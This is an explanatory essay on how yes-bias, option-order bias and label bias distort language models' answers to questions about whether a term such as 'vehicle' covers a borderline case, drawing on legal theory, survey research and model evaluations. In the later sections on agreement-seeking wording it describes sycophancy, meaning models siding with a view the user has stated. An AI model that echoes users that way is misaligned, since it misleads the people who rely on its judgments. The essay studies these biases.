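# Yes-bias, option-order bias and label bias when language models judge whether a term covers a case

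## Asking a model whether a term covers a case

"No vehicles in the park" is an imaginary rule that legal theorists use to discuss how a general word applies to particular cases. It comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a legal rule against taking a vehicle into a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is much less clear whether it covers Hart's other examples: bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. Later writers added more examples. Schlag (1999), in *No Vehicles in the Park*, mentions an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair.

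A membership question is a question about whether a term covers a given case, such as "Is a wheelchair a vehicle?" People now ask such questions of language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. A model's answer depends partly on the meaning it assigns to the term. It also depends on features of the question that are unrelated to the case, such as whether "yes" means that the term covers the case or that it doesn't, which option comes first, and which option is labeled A.

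### Why any specification raises such questions

Hart thought that general words could work only in this way. For "vehicle" to be useful in a rule, it needs standard instances that nobody doubts, which Hart called the core of its meaning. Around the core is a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard instances but lack others. New inventions keep adding to the penumbra. For example, an electric scooter has wheels and a motor and carries a person along a road, as a car does, but it also folds up and fits under a desk. Nothing about the scooter determines which of these features counts, so on Hart's account somebody has to decide and answer for the decision.

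The same holds for any specification, meaning a written text that states how a system should behave or what a rule applies to. Its writers choose the terms before they have seen the cases. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives an example modelled on a real American lawsuit, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* A contractor who is insured against claims from "landscaping" work installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard. The daughter gets hurt on it, the family sues and wins, and the contractor turns to the insurer. Whether the insurer has to pay depends on whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. Schneider and Anastasopoulos report that judges have begun to consider giving hard questions like this to chatbots, and they present the trampoline case as a prompt that ends with an instruction to answer "yes or no".

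Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the original debate, did not accept that the word alone settles even the clear cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells his example, in which some patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller doubted that the rule ought to keep it out, and doubted that anyone could even say whether it was a "vehicle" for this rule without knowing what the rule was for. Anyone who writes a question for a model has to take a side, even if unintentionally, because "Is this truck a vehicle?" and "Does the rule keep this truck out?" are different questions. A model could answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other without contradicting itself.

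The extension of a term is the set of cases it covers. A model's reading of a term is what the model takes the term to cover, independent of the form of the question. We can only infer a reading from the model's answers, and every question we ask has some particular form.

### Borderline cases and graded membership

A borderline case is one on which competent speakers disagree or hesitate about whether the term applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases from absolute ones. A case is relative if some method of inquiry could settle it. For example, people judging by eye may be unsure whether a boy is obese, and a body-mass calculation may settle the matter. A case is absolute if no possible method could settle it, and the doubt then comes from the concept rather than from missing information. Many membership questions seem to be absolute,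 since someone could know everything about an electric scooter and still not know whether to call it a vehicle.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, showed thirty college students 540 pairs of an item and a category, and asked them in two separate sessions whether each item belonged to its category. The students agreed with each other and kept their answers on clear cases, such as whether chairs or cucumbers are furniture. On borderline items, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with each other and often reversed themselves. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that the sessions were some weeks apart and that students changed their minds on borderline items up to 22 percent of the time. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, cites another example from the study, in which students disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle and individual students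 judged it inconsistently.

One way to describe these results is that membership comes in degrees. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, gives each item a degree of membership from 0, for a clear non-member, to 1, for a clear member, and estimates it by the share of "yes" answers. Degree of membership differs from typicality, which is how representative an item is of its category. Robins are more typical birds than penguins, but nearly everyone calls both birds, so both have a degree of membership of 1.

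Hampton explains this by proposing that typicality and degree of membership both depend on how similar an item is to the category's prototype. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises. Degree of membership follows an S-shaped curve, staying near 0 for dissimilar items, rising through the borderline region and levelling off near 1. When Hampton plotted the 1978 judgments for 482 items in 17 categories, the curve fitted them well as a first approximation.

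All this makes it awkward to mark a model's answers right or wrong. Suppose that 55 percent of people would call an electric scooter a vehicle. A model that answers "no" is not wrong in the way it would be if it answered "no" about a car. The mathematician Émile Borel, whom Égré quotes, wrote in 1907 that questions about whether a word like "heap" applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer." Some philosophers, the epistemicists, hold instead that a vague word has a sharp boundary that speakers don't know. Even if they are right, we can't use the boundary to mark answers, because nobody knows where it is. Whoever writes a specification can settle a case by stipulation, for instance by writing that "vehicle" includes electric scooters, and then a contrary answer is an error. But most terms in most specifications have no such clause, and no list of inclusions can cover every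 case.

Without an answer key, one can still compare how often people and a model answer "yes" about an item. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, have released the 1978 data in machine-readable form, and the law professor Kevin Tobia has surveyed people about the word "vehicle". But the students in 1978 were also choosing between "yes" and "no", so if people lean toward one of those words, the human figures already include that bias.

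### Four ways of taking an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities come from training. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) describes the basic kind of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text to estimate the probabilities of missing words in context.

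A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text and does not necessarily treat a question as a request. Given "Is an electric scooter a vehicle?", it may well produce another question, since questions often come in lists. Researchers therefore write the prompt so that an answer is the natural continuation, for example by ending it with "Answer:". An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests paired with suitable responses, and often then on people's preferences between responses. It normally answers the question. The chatbots that judges might consult are instruction-tuned.

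The simplest way to get an answer from either kind of model is to have the software choose the most likely token at every step and record the result. This takes little compute and is, in principle, repeatable. But it discards how strongly the model favours its answer, which is the information that matters most in a borderline case. A model that favours "yes" by 51 to 49 gives the same answer as one that favours it by 99 to 1.

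Repeated sampling recovers some of that information. The software now draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers. If 60 replies out of 100 are "yes", the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the underlying rate probably lies between 50 and 70 percent. This rate is only loosely comparable to Hampton's degree of membership, because thirty students each learned the word separately, whereas a hundred samples all come from one model. The rate also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw.

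Where the probabilities are available, one can read them directly instead of drawing repeated answers. First-token probability is the probability that the model gives to each possible first piece of its answer. If the model gives 0.48 to "Yes" and 0.32 to "No", the share of "yes" among the two is 0.48 / 0.80, again 60 percent, from a single query. Part of the remaining 0.20 may belong to "yes" without the capital, and part to "It", as the opening of "It depends". A first token can also mislead, since "No" may be the start of "No doubt it is". Some commercial services do not release the probabilities, and when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the first token of its output is not yet an answer.

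A variant of first-token probability replaces the question with an unfinished statement and measures the probability of the next word. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, gave models the words "A robin is a" and measured the probability of "bird" as the next word. They kept the category word fixed and changed only the item, partly because the probability of a word like "robin" also reflects how common the word is. They state their assumption that a model assigns higher probability to more plausible sentences. The variant is useful here because it involves no "yes", list of options or letters. However, few people who consult a model about a contract will ask this way.

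The fourth way to get an answer is to let the model write freely and then classify the text as "covered", "not covered" or "undecided". This allows the kind of reply that Borel would have preferred, but the classifier then has to deal with ambiguous replies. For example, "a scooter is generally a vehicle, though a park rule may not be aimed at scooters" could reasonably go into any of the three categories. The classifier is often a second language model, which then has to choose from a set of options itself.

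### Three pulls on the same question

Answer bias is any effect on a model's answer that comes from the form of the question rather than from the case. The invented answers below use the electric scooter to illustrate the three main kinds. In these examples the bias determines the answer, but in practice it may only shift the probabilities.

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes" more often than the content of the questions warrants, and no-bias is the same tendency toward "no". Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether an electric scooter is a vehicle, and "yes" again when asked whether an electric scooter falls outside the term "vehicle". Yes-bias would explain both answers, which no single reading of "vehicle" can support.

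Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its position, usually first or last. For example, a model answers "a vehicle" when asked "Is an electric scooter a vehicle or not a vehicle?" When the order is reversed to "not a vehicle or a vehicle?", it answers "not a vehicle", again choosing the first option.

Label bias is a tendency to choose an option because of the symbol or word that names it. For example, a model asked whether a scooter is a vehicle picks A when "A: vehicle" is listed above "B: not a vehicle". The researcher then swaps only the letters, so that "B: vehicle" is above "A: not a vehicle". The model picks A again, which changes its verdict on the scooter even though the descriptions are in the same order.

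Most people would, without thinking, write the question like this: "Is an electric scooter a vehicle? A: yes. B: no." If the model replies "A", its reading of "vehicle" may include scooters, but a bias toward "yes", the first option or the letter A could produce the same reply. By convention, "yes" comes first and gets the first letter, so all three biases favor "A" and we can't separate their effects. Asking a thousand times would give a precise estimate of how often the model replies "A" to this form, but that figure would still combine the model's reading of "vehicle" with any biases present. Dropping the letters removes only the label bias. In the trampoline prompt, which ends in "yes or no", the word "yes" still comes first.

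These biases are hard to detect with clear cases. Suppose the probability of answering "vehicle" follows an S-shaped curve, eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x is how strongly the case itself favours that answer. A car at x = 5 then gets "vehicle" 99 percent of the time, and a scooter at x = 0.2 gets it 55 percent of the time. If some feature of the question's form subtracts 0.5 from x in both cases, the car stays at 99 percent, but the scooter drops to 43 percent and its most likely answer changes to "not a vehicle". A model can therefore answer every clear case correctly even if the form of the question determines its answers to borderline ones.

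A changed answer also doesn't prove that the form of the question caused the change. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed their answers about bookends when asked the same question twice, and a sampled model can do the same. Changes caused by this kind of hesitation should go in both directions, whereas a bias makes most of the changes, over many cases, favour the same word, position or letter.

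## The pull toward "yes" or "no"

Survey researchers studied yes-bias in people for decades before anyone looked for it in language models. They call it acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gives the example of asking "Is the weather good?" instead of "Is the weather good or bad?" Braun also cites an estimate by the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick that the effect is around 10 percent. Survey designers therefore try to avoid yes/no and agree/disagree questions.

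Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, describe two explanations for yes-bias in people. The usual one is social: people say "yes" because they want approval, defer to whoever is asking, or want to avoid an argument. The other is that "yes" may become people's default if it is the more common answer in the language they hear, especially as children.

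Base language models can be used to test the frequency explanation separately from the desire to please, because they are trained only to predict text. If the frequency of "yes" is enough to produce the bias, base models should have it too. Instruction-tuned models are less suitable for this test because their training often rewards responses that people like.

### Measuring a lean

Bhatt and Ivanova use a simple bias score:

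bias = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

A model that always answers "no" scores −1 and one that always answers "yes" scores +1. A score of 0 indicates no bias only if "yes" and "no" are each correct for half of the questions.

In one experiment, Braun asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether each of 755 clauses from German consumer contracts was void. Annotators had marked only 37 of them as potentially void, so a model that agreed with the annotators on every clause would score −0.90 without being biased. GPT-4o answered "yes" 283 times and "no" 472 times, which gives −0.25. It called far more clauses void than the annotators did, even though its score suggests a moderate no-bias.

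We can remove the effect of the mix by scoring the two kinds of question separately. Let h be the share of "yes" answers among questions whose correct answer is "yes", and f the share of "yes" answers among questions whose correct answer is "no". With equal numbers of each, the overall share of "yes" is (h + f)/2, and the bias score is h + f − 1. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, define bias as accuracy on the "yes" questions minus accuracy on the "no" questions. If the model answers every question "yes" or "no", their measure is h − (1 − f), which also equals h + f − 1 and doesn't depend on how many questions of each kind there are. For GPT-4o on the German clauses it is −0.12, because the model recognised 51 percent of the void clauses and 63 percent of the valid ones. The model leaned slightly toward "no",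 but its main problem was that it could hardly tell void clauses from valid ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no decisions, has separate measures for these two things. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. The criterion is how much evidence they require before they answer "yes". The standard formulas are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

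criterion: c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. A respondent with a negative criterion answers "yes" on weak evidence, and one with a positive criterion needs strong evidence to do so.

Suppose that two invented models, P and Q, judge 100 clear vehicles and 100 clear non-vehicles:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
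| "Yes" to the 100 vehicles | 90 | 50 |
| "Yes" to the 100 non-vehicles | 50 | 10 |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Bias score | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.64 | +0.64 |

Models P and Q are both right 70 percent of the time and are equally good at telling vehicles from non-vehicles. But a park that used P to enforce its rule would turn away half of the non-vehicles, and a park that used Q would let in half of the vehicles. In the earlier example, the form of the question subtracted 0.5 from the electric scooter's score, which was a shift in criterion of this kind.

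All of these measures except the raw score need an answer key, and borderline cases don't have one. Researchers therefore measure the bias toward "yes" or "no" on questions with known answers, and anyone who applies the result to borderline cases such as electric scooters has to assume that it carries over. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking about each case twice, once whether it is inside the term and once whether it is outside. "Yes" should then be correct for one question in each pair, whatever the right answer is. In practice, though, negation creates its own difficulties.

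### The same models can lean both ways

Bhatt and Ivanova built two balanced sets of questions. The first pairs a concept that has some property with a randomly chosen concept that lacks it: "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" They used 2,100 of these. They are close to membership questions, because each asks, without further context, whether a general description applies to a kind of thing. The second set has 2,056 questions, each following a sentence that determines the answer. For example, after reading that Chao is making Yan's job easier, the model has to answer "Is Chao helping Yan?"

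Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 openly released models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo). Each family contributed two base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts. Instead of letting the models write freely, they added up the probabilities of the variants of "Yes", did the same for "No", and recorded the answer with the higher total, so a model couldn't hedge.

When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned toward "yes" on the concept questions. On the questions with context, MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "no". Bhatt and Ivanova also tried a prompt with a one-line instruction and two solved examples, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". This prompt changed MPT's slight yes-bias on the concept questions to a no-bias, and it generally reduced the bias in the other three families.

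Instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions. The difference in bias score was about 0.15 on the concept questions, with or without the solved examples. On the questions with context, it was 0.17 with the examples but only 0.04 without them. In these model families, then, instruction tuning did not make models say "yes" more indiscriminately, even though it is supposed to make them agreeable.

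Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that human yes-bias is mainly social, since models that learn from the statistics of text don't reproduce it consistently. Their results count against a simple version of the frequency explanation, in which models favor "yes" on every kind of question because it is more common in the training text. But the results are compatible with a subtler version, in which a model learns how often "yes" follows a particular kind of question. That frequency could easily differ between questions about iguanas and questions about Chao and Yan. They also tested two ways of subtracting the bias, and only the one fitted to each dataset separately worked reliably, which is also consistent with this version.

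### Legal classification and the choice of baseline

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues were the first to look specifically for acquiescence, the tendency to agree, in language models. They took 176 survey questions that offered two descriptions, such as whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the pandemic, and rewrote them in the form "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now...?" They then compared 50 sampled answers per question from each of nine models. The models didn't consistently shift toward agreement as people do. Among the base versions of Meta's Llama 2, the smallest and largest models shifted toward agreement and the middle one shifted away from it. Typing errors also changed the models' answers, though they don't affect people's answers much.

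Braun thought "wouldn't you agree" was a poor test because it's unclear what a "yes" or "no" to it means. In his own study, he gave five models 7,595 questions, each in five wordings, for a total of 37,975 variants. The questions come from nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Many are about whether a term covers a case, such as whether a clause is a non-compete clause, whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, or whether a sentence is a definition.

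The neutral wording offers two descriptions, for example "Hearsay" or "Other Statement". The other four wordings take a yes/no answer:

- "Is there hearsay?"
- "Do you agree there is hearsay?"
- "Don't you agree there is hearsay?"
- "Do you disagree there is hearsay?"

In English, switching from the neutral wording to the plain yes/no question increased the number of negative classifications in every model, by 31 to 203 percent. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern. Braun concludes that, in English, the models are biased toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

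The problem with this conclusion is that the neutral wording wasn't neutral. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first description for 2,915 of the 3,394 English questions, or 86 percent, although that description was correct for only 1,679 of them. (The "8B" in a model's name means it has eight billion parameters, the values it learns in training.) Three of the other four models also chose the first description much too often. Almost any unbiased question would produce more negative answers than this wording did. The descriptions also weren't always equivalent to "yes" and "no". For liability caps, the choice was between "Cap" and "Uncapped", and "Uncapped" is an odd label for a clause that has nothing to do with liability.

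Since "yes" is correct for almost exactly half of the English questions, we can calculate plain bias scores from Braun's counts and leave the neutral wording out:

| Model | Plain yes/no question | "Do you disagree...?" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.23 | +0.57 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.41 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 | +0.84 |
| GPT-4o | −0.26 | +0.13 |

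Mistral, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o lean toward "no" on the plain question, and the other two models lean toward "yes". All five lean toward "yes" when asked whether they disagree with the classification. The first three therefore seem to reject the classification too often, rather than to have a general preference for the word "no".

GPT-4o's answers about liability caps suggest one reason. The set contains 623 clauses with a cap and 623 without. Asked directly whether each clause specified a cap, the model answered "yes" for only 209 of the clauses with one, but it made almost no mistakes on the others. Asked whether it disagreed that the clause specified a cap, it said it disagreed for 339 of the 623 clauses with one. Braun's prompt defined a cap to include time limits on bringing a claim, which is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. A model that read "cap" more narrowly would miss many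 of these clauses under either wording. Those errors would come from its reading of "cap" rather than from an answer bias, but a bias score can't distinguish between the two.

### The competence floor

Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models, including some from 2026, on 14,320 English prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In a typical prompt, the premise is that Savir must be at a party, and the question is whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes", but it would be "no" if the premise were only that Savir might be at the party. The researchers also asked every question in a negated form, such as "Is it false that...?", which reverses the correct answer. The questions test logic rather than whether a term covers a case, but they make a lean toward either answer easier to see because each kind of inference appears both with "yes"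 and with "no" as the correct answer.

Their main measure, the competence floor, is the lower of a model's accuracy on the "yes" questions and its accuracy on the "no" questions. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that answers at random has a floor of about 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the highest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

The other 20 models may still have done better than chance overall. Models P and Q in the example above are right 70 percent of the time, yet each has a floor of exactly 0.5. In general, the floor equals the average of the two accuracies minus half the size of the bias, so a low floor can come from poor judgment, a large bias or both. The strong correlation that Hasan and colleagues report between large biases and low floors also follows partly from this formula.

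Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no". The table below shows six of them. Its columns for affirmative and negated questions are calculated from the accuracies that Hasan and colleagues report for each condition.

| Model | Correct | Bias, all questions | Bias, affirmative | Bias, negated | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | −0.25 | +0.02 | −0.51 | 0.57 |
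| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61% | −0.39 | −0.26 | −0.53 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60% | +0.28 | +0.54 | +0.01 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | +0.84 | +0.97 | +0.72 | 0.10 |

Qwen3 8B and 14B have nearly the same accuracy but opposite biases. Bhatt and Ivanova found that all the models in a family leaned the same way on a given dataset, but these two belong to the same family, so that pattern doesn't hold in general. The smallest Qwen3 model answered "yes" to nearly every affirmative question, so its 55 percent accuracy is almost useless as a measure of how well it understands the words.

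Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.7 have essentially no bias on affirmative questions. Their lean toward "no" comes entirely from negated questions, where the answer key is open to dispute. Suppose that Savir might be at the party. This leaves open how likely Savir is to be there, so it doesn't follow that Savir will probably be there, or that this is false. Hasan and colleagues count "yes" as the correct answer to "Is it false that it is probable...?", but "no" seems at least as defensible. They avoided this problem when they asked whether drawing the conclusion was valid or invalid, and Gemma 4 31B was then right practically every time.

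This objection makes little difference to the weaker models' results. On the affirmative questions alone, 10 of the 29 models are above 0.5 instead of 9. However, Hasan and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and set it to the lowest level elsewhere, so the figures may not apply to models that reason for longer before answering.

### Why the direction varies

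The Savir example suggests that "no" can mean either that a claim is false or only that nothing has established it. Someone who thinks the word "vehicle" leaves electric scooters undecided might answer "no" both when asked whether a scooter is a vehicle and when asked whether it falls outside the term. These answers may reflect doubt about the case rather than a preference for the word "no".

There is some evidence that models use "no" in this way. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024), an early report of no-bias, found it after converting complex reasoning problems into yes/no questions. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) examined whether the bias depends on what a model knows. For each of four models, they sorted the questions in seven datasets by whether the model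 knew the answer, was mistaken, or lacked the relevant knowledge. For the yes/no datasets, they had the model choose among a statement, its negation and "I don't know" in three different orders, and kept only the questions on which its choice stayed the same.

Song and colleagues then put each question in two formats, one that required a "Yes" or "No" and one that offered two options with equivalent content. They counted only the additional lean toward "no" in the yes/no format as negative bias, so a model that rejected too many claims in both formats would not score as biased. The bias was strongest on questions where the model lacked knowledge. On those questions, 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset scored above zero for negative bias. When the models could also answer "Unanswerable", they switched to it more often from "no" than from "yes". On questions where the correct answer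 was "yes" but Qwen2.5 7B didn't know it, the model switched 94 percent of its "no" answers and 30 percent of its "yes" answers.

Supplying the relevant facts also reduced the bias, but asking the models to reason step by step before answering usually increased it. Reasoning therefore may not remove the problem, though all four models date from 2024 or earlier and later models have had much more training in reasoning.

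If borderline cases affect models the way missing knowledge does, we should expect more unwarranted "no" answers about electric scooters than about cars. Song and colleagues didn't test this, and borderline cases differ from missing knowledge in that more facts can't settle an absolute borderline case.

Models can be biased toward a particular judgment as well as a particular word. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models gave more negative judgments when they had to choose between two categories than when they answered on a continuous scale. To find out how much of this came from the word "no", they had models classify the sentiment of texts in several ways, including with the letters K and L, with "yes" meaning positive, and with "no" meaning positive. They found both a bias toward judging texts negative and a separate preference for the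 word "No". An ordinary yes/no question about whether a text is positive would combine the two effects.

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, similarly points out that "no" in the usual format is at once a verdict, a word and the last option. An apparent yes-bias may therefore be position bias, or it may be verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative verdict that persists after the answer word, position and label are balanced.

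A model's lean also depends on the content of the question. Hasan and colleagues found that 28 of their 29 models leaned toward "yes" on the inference from "probably" to "might", which most of them found easy. On the harder inference from "might" to "probably", which is invalid, 12 leaned toward "yes" and 17 toward "no". It therefore makes little sense to give a model a single yes-bias of, say, +0.2. The figure describes a model on a particular set of questions asked in a particular way, so someone who wants to know how a model leans on the terms of an insurance policy has to measure it on questions about such terms.

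### Do models simply agree?

There is quite good evidence that wording that asks for agreement moves a model toward "yes" from wherever it started. The stronger, common complaint that chatbots agree with whatever one puts to them is wrong for about half of the models in these studies when they answer plain yes/no questions.

Braun's English results fit this claim, although his conclusion emphasises the opposite. GPT-4o answered "yes" to 37 percent of the plain questions, 42 percent of the "Do you agree" questions and 47 percent of the "Don't you agree" questions. The share of "yes" answers rose in the same order in all five models. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency in Large Language Models*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) also found that many models answered "yes" more often when a question contained an agreement-seeking expression. Their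 analysis suggests that some of these tendencies exist before instruction tuning, so training on people's preferences can't be the whole explanation. Text written by people presumably contains many "Don't you agree...?" questions answered with "yes".

Negation with "not" has a similar effect. Hasan and colleagues compared questions such as "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5 percent of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 84.5 percent of those with "not correct" or "not valid", even though the answer key was the same. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, and a "yes" then means that the statement is correct. The model may have understood the question in that sense. "Is an electric scooter not a vehicle?" is therefore a poor question for checking a specification, since a "yes"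 could mean either that it is one or that it isn't. "Does an electric scooter fall outside the term 'vehicle'?" is clumsier but has only one meaning. Replacing a word with its opposite isn't a safe alternative to "not" in general, however, because Takayama and colleagues found that models were particularly prone to inconsistent answers after this kind of rewording.

Sycophancy is a different tendency, which requires that the user has expressed a view. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026), a study of models that evaluate other models' work, describes it under the name of agreement bias as aligning with the user's viewpoint and repeating it without evaluation. To separate it from yes-bias, we can give a model two prompts:

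- "I think an electric scooter is a vehicle. Is it?"
- "I don't think an electric scooter is a vehicle. Is it?"

A purely sycophantic model answers "yes" to the first prompt and "no" to the second, while a model with only a yes-bias answers "yes" to both. The first prompt alone therefore can't distinguish sycophancy from yes-bias. On the second, the two biases favor opposite answers and may cancel, so a model with both can appear to have neither.

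Some wordings fall between the two because they hint at a view without stating it. From *"An electric scooter is a vehicle, right?"*, most people would infer what the speaker believes. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compares neutral questions with tagged ones like this across 106 models and treats the tag's effect as sycophancy. The same could apply to "Don't you agree", in which case part of the increase in Braun's results is also sycophancy.

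A question can also steer the answer by taking something for granted. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, distinguishes this effect from social pressure and attributes it to models reasoning from a false presupposition in the question. For example, "Which vehicle rules apply to an electric scooter?" assumes that the scooter is a vehicle. A model that answers by listing rules has accepted this without considering whether the term covers the scooter, even though the user hasn't expressed an opinion or asked for a "yes".

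## The pull of an option's position and label

A membership question can avoid "yes" and "no" by listing the two verdicts: "Does 'vehicle' cover an electric scooter? A. It is covered. B. It is not covered. Answer:" The reply is then a letter, so a preference for the word "yes" can't affect it. But a model may still favor whichever verdict comes first, or whichever is labeled A, regardless of what it takes "vehicle" to mean.

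### How a model gets from the options to a letter

A language model processes a prompt from left to right. At each token it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If "It is covered" comes before "It is not covered", the model processes the first option with access to the question but not to the second option, and processes the second with access to both the question and the first. This difference exists whatever the content of the options.

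Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They used four-option science questions and a copying task, in which the prompt states that an object is white and then asks for its color. They mainly used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal state at one point in the prompt. At the line break after each option, a probe could predict fairly well whether that option was correct. After the last option, another probe could identify the winning option before the model reached the word "Answer".

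The winner at that stage might be an option's text or its letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the texts in place. Right after the options, the probe could still locate the winning text but couldn't identify its new letter. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed. This suggests that the models first pick an option and then find its symbol, a step researchers call symbol binding.

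A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Wong and colleagues therefore also copied parts of the internal state from one run into another with a different correct answer. Copying the information about the overall winner had almost no effect right after the options, but changed the reply at the last token before the answer. Copying the signal about whether each individual option was correct did have an effect at the earlier line breaks, mainly when they moved it to the option with the same letter. So letters may already matter while the model is reading the options, and the two stages are probably less separate than the probes suggest.

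*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model arrives at an answer letter. A model updates its internal state in a series of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Olmo 7B Instruct, only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer did much to promote any answer letter. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model at first gave noticeable probability to the original letters, even though they were not in the prompt, and switched to the new letters only in a late layer. The Qwen model also had an early preference for A in ordinary prompts, perhaps because "A" is common in text.

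These results indicate where the two biases could enter. Position can matter while the model evaluates the options, because it reads the first one with nothing to compare it to. Wong and colleagues suggest this explanation for their finding that the internal state at the first option's symbol differs from the states at later symbols. A label's prior probability, meaning the probability it would have whatever the options were, can matter when the model outputs the token for the option it has chosen.

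However, neither study measured how much bias comes from each step, and their models have at most eight billion parameters. Wiegreffe and colleagues also describe earlier work on Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters, which found attention heads that pick out the correct letter. Another team traced GPT-2's preference for "A" to particular internal components and greatly reduced it by changing a single vector. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the same change may not work on a current chatbot.

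### One answer in several spellings

The last step assigns probability to tokens, and several different tokens can correspond to the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with the question of which North American nation has the most people. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gave "USA" the higher probability. When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", it gave "Canada" the higher probability. Most of the probability for the right answer presumably went to more common names that were no longer on the list. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition and note that it can occur even between strings that differ only in capitalization.

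Suppose that a model distributes its first-token probability on the scooter question like this, with the remaining 0.15 on openings such as "It":

| | Initial capital | Lower case | All capitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| "No" | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

A researcher who compares only "Yes" and "No" will record that the scooter is not a vehicle, although adding up the variants, as Bhatt and Ivanova did, gives the opposite result. If a model spreads "yes" over more variants than "no" in most of its answers, comparing only "Yes" and "No" will also show a no-bias that does not reflect the model's judgments.

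In an earlier paper, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition cannot change the winner. Let p₁ be the probability of the leading option and p₂ that of the runner-up. The worst case is that all the probability outside the listed options belongs to other spellings of the runner-up. With two options, that probability is 1 − p₁ − p₂, so the winner is safe if

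1 − p₁ − p₂ < p₁ − p₂

This simplifies to p₁ > 0.5, so spelling can't matter in a two-option question if one exact token has more than half of all the probability. In the table above, the leading token has only 0.35. Borderline cases are especially likely to fail this test. A model that splits its probability 0.49 to 0.48 fails even though only 0.03 lies elsewhere.

Listing the options in the prompt reduces the problem, because the prompt then shows which spelling to use. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition could have affected at most 5 percent of the answers from instruction-tuned models. But listing the options made some base models less accurate.

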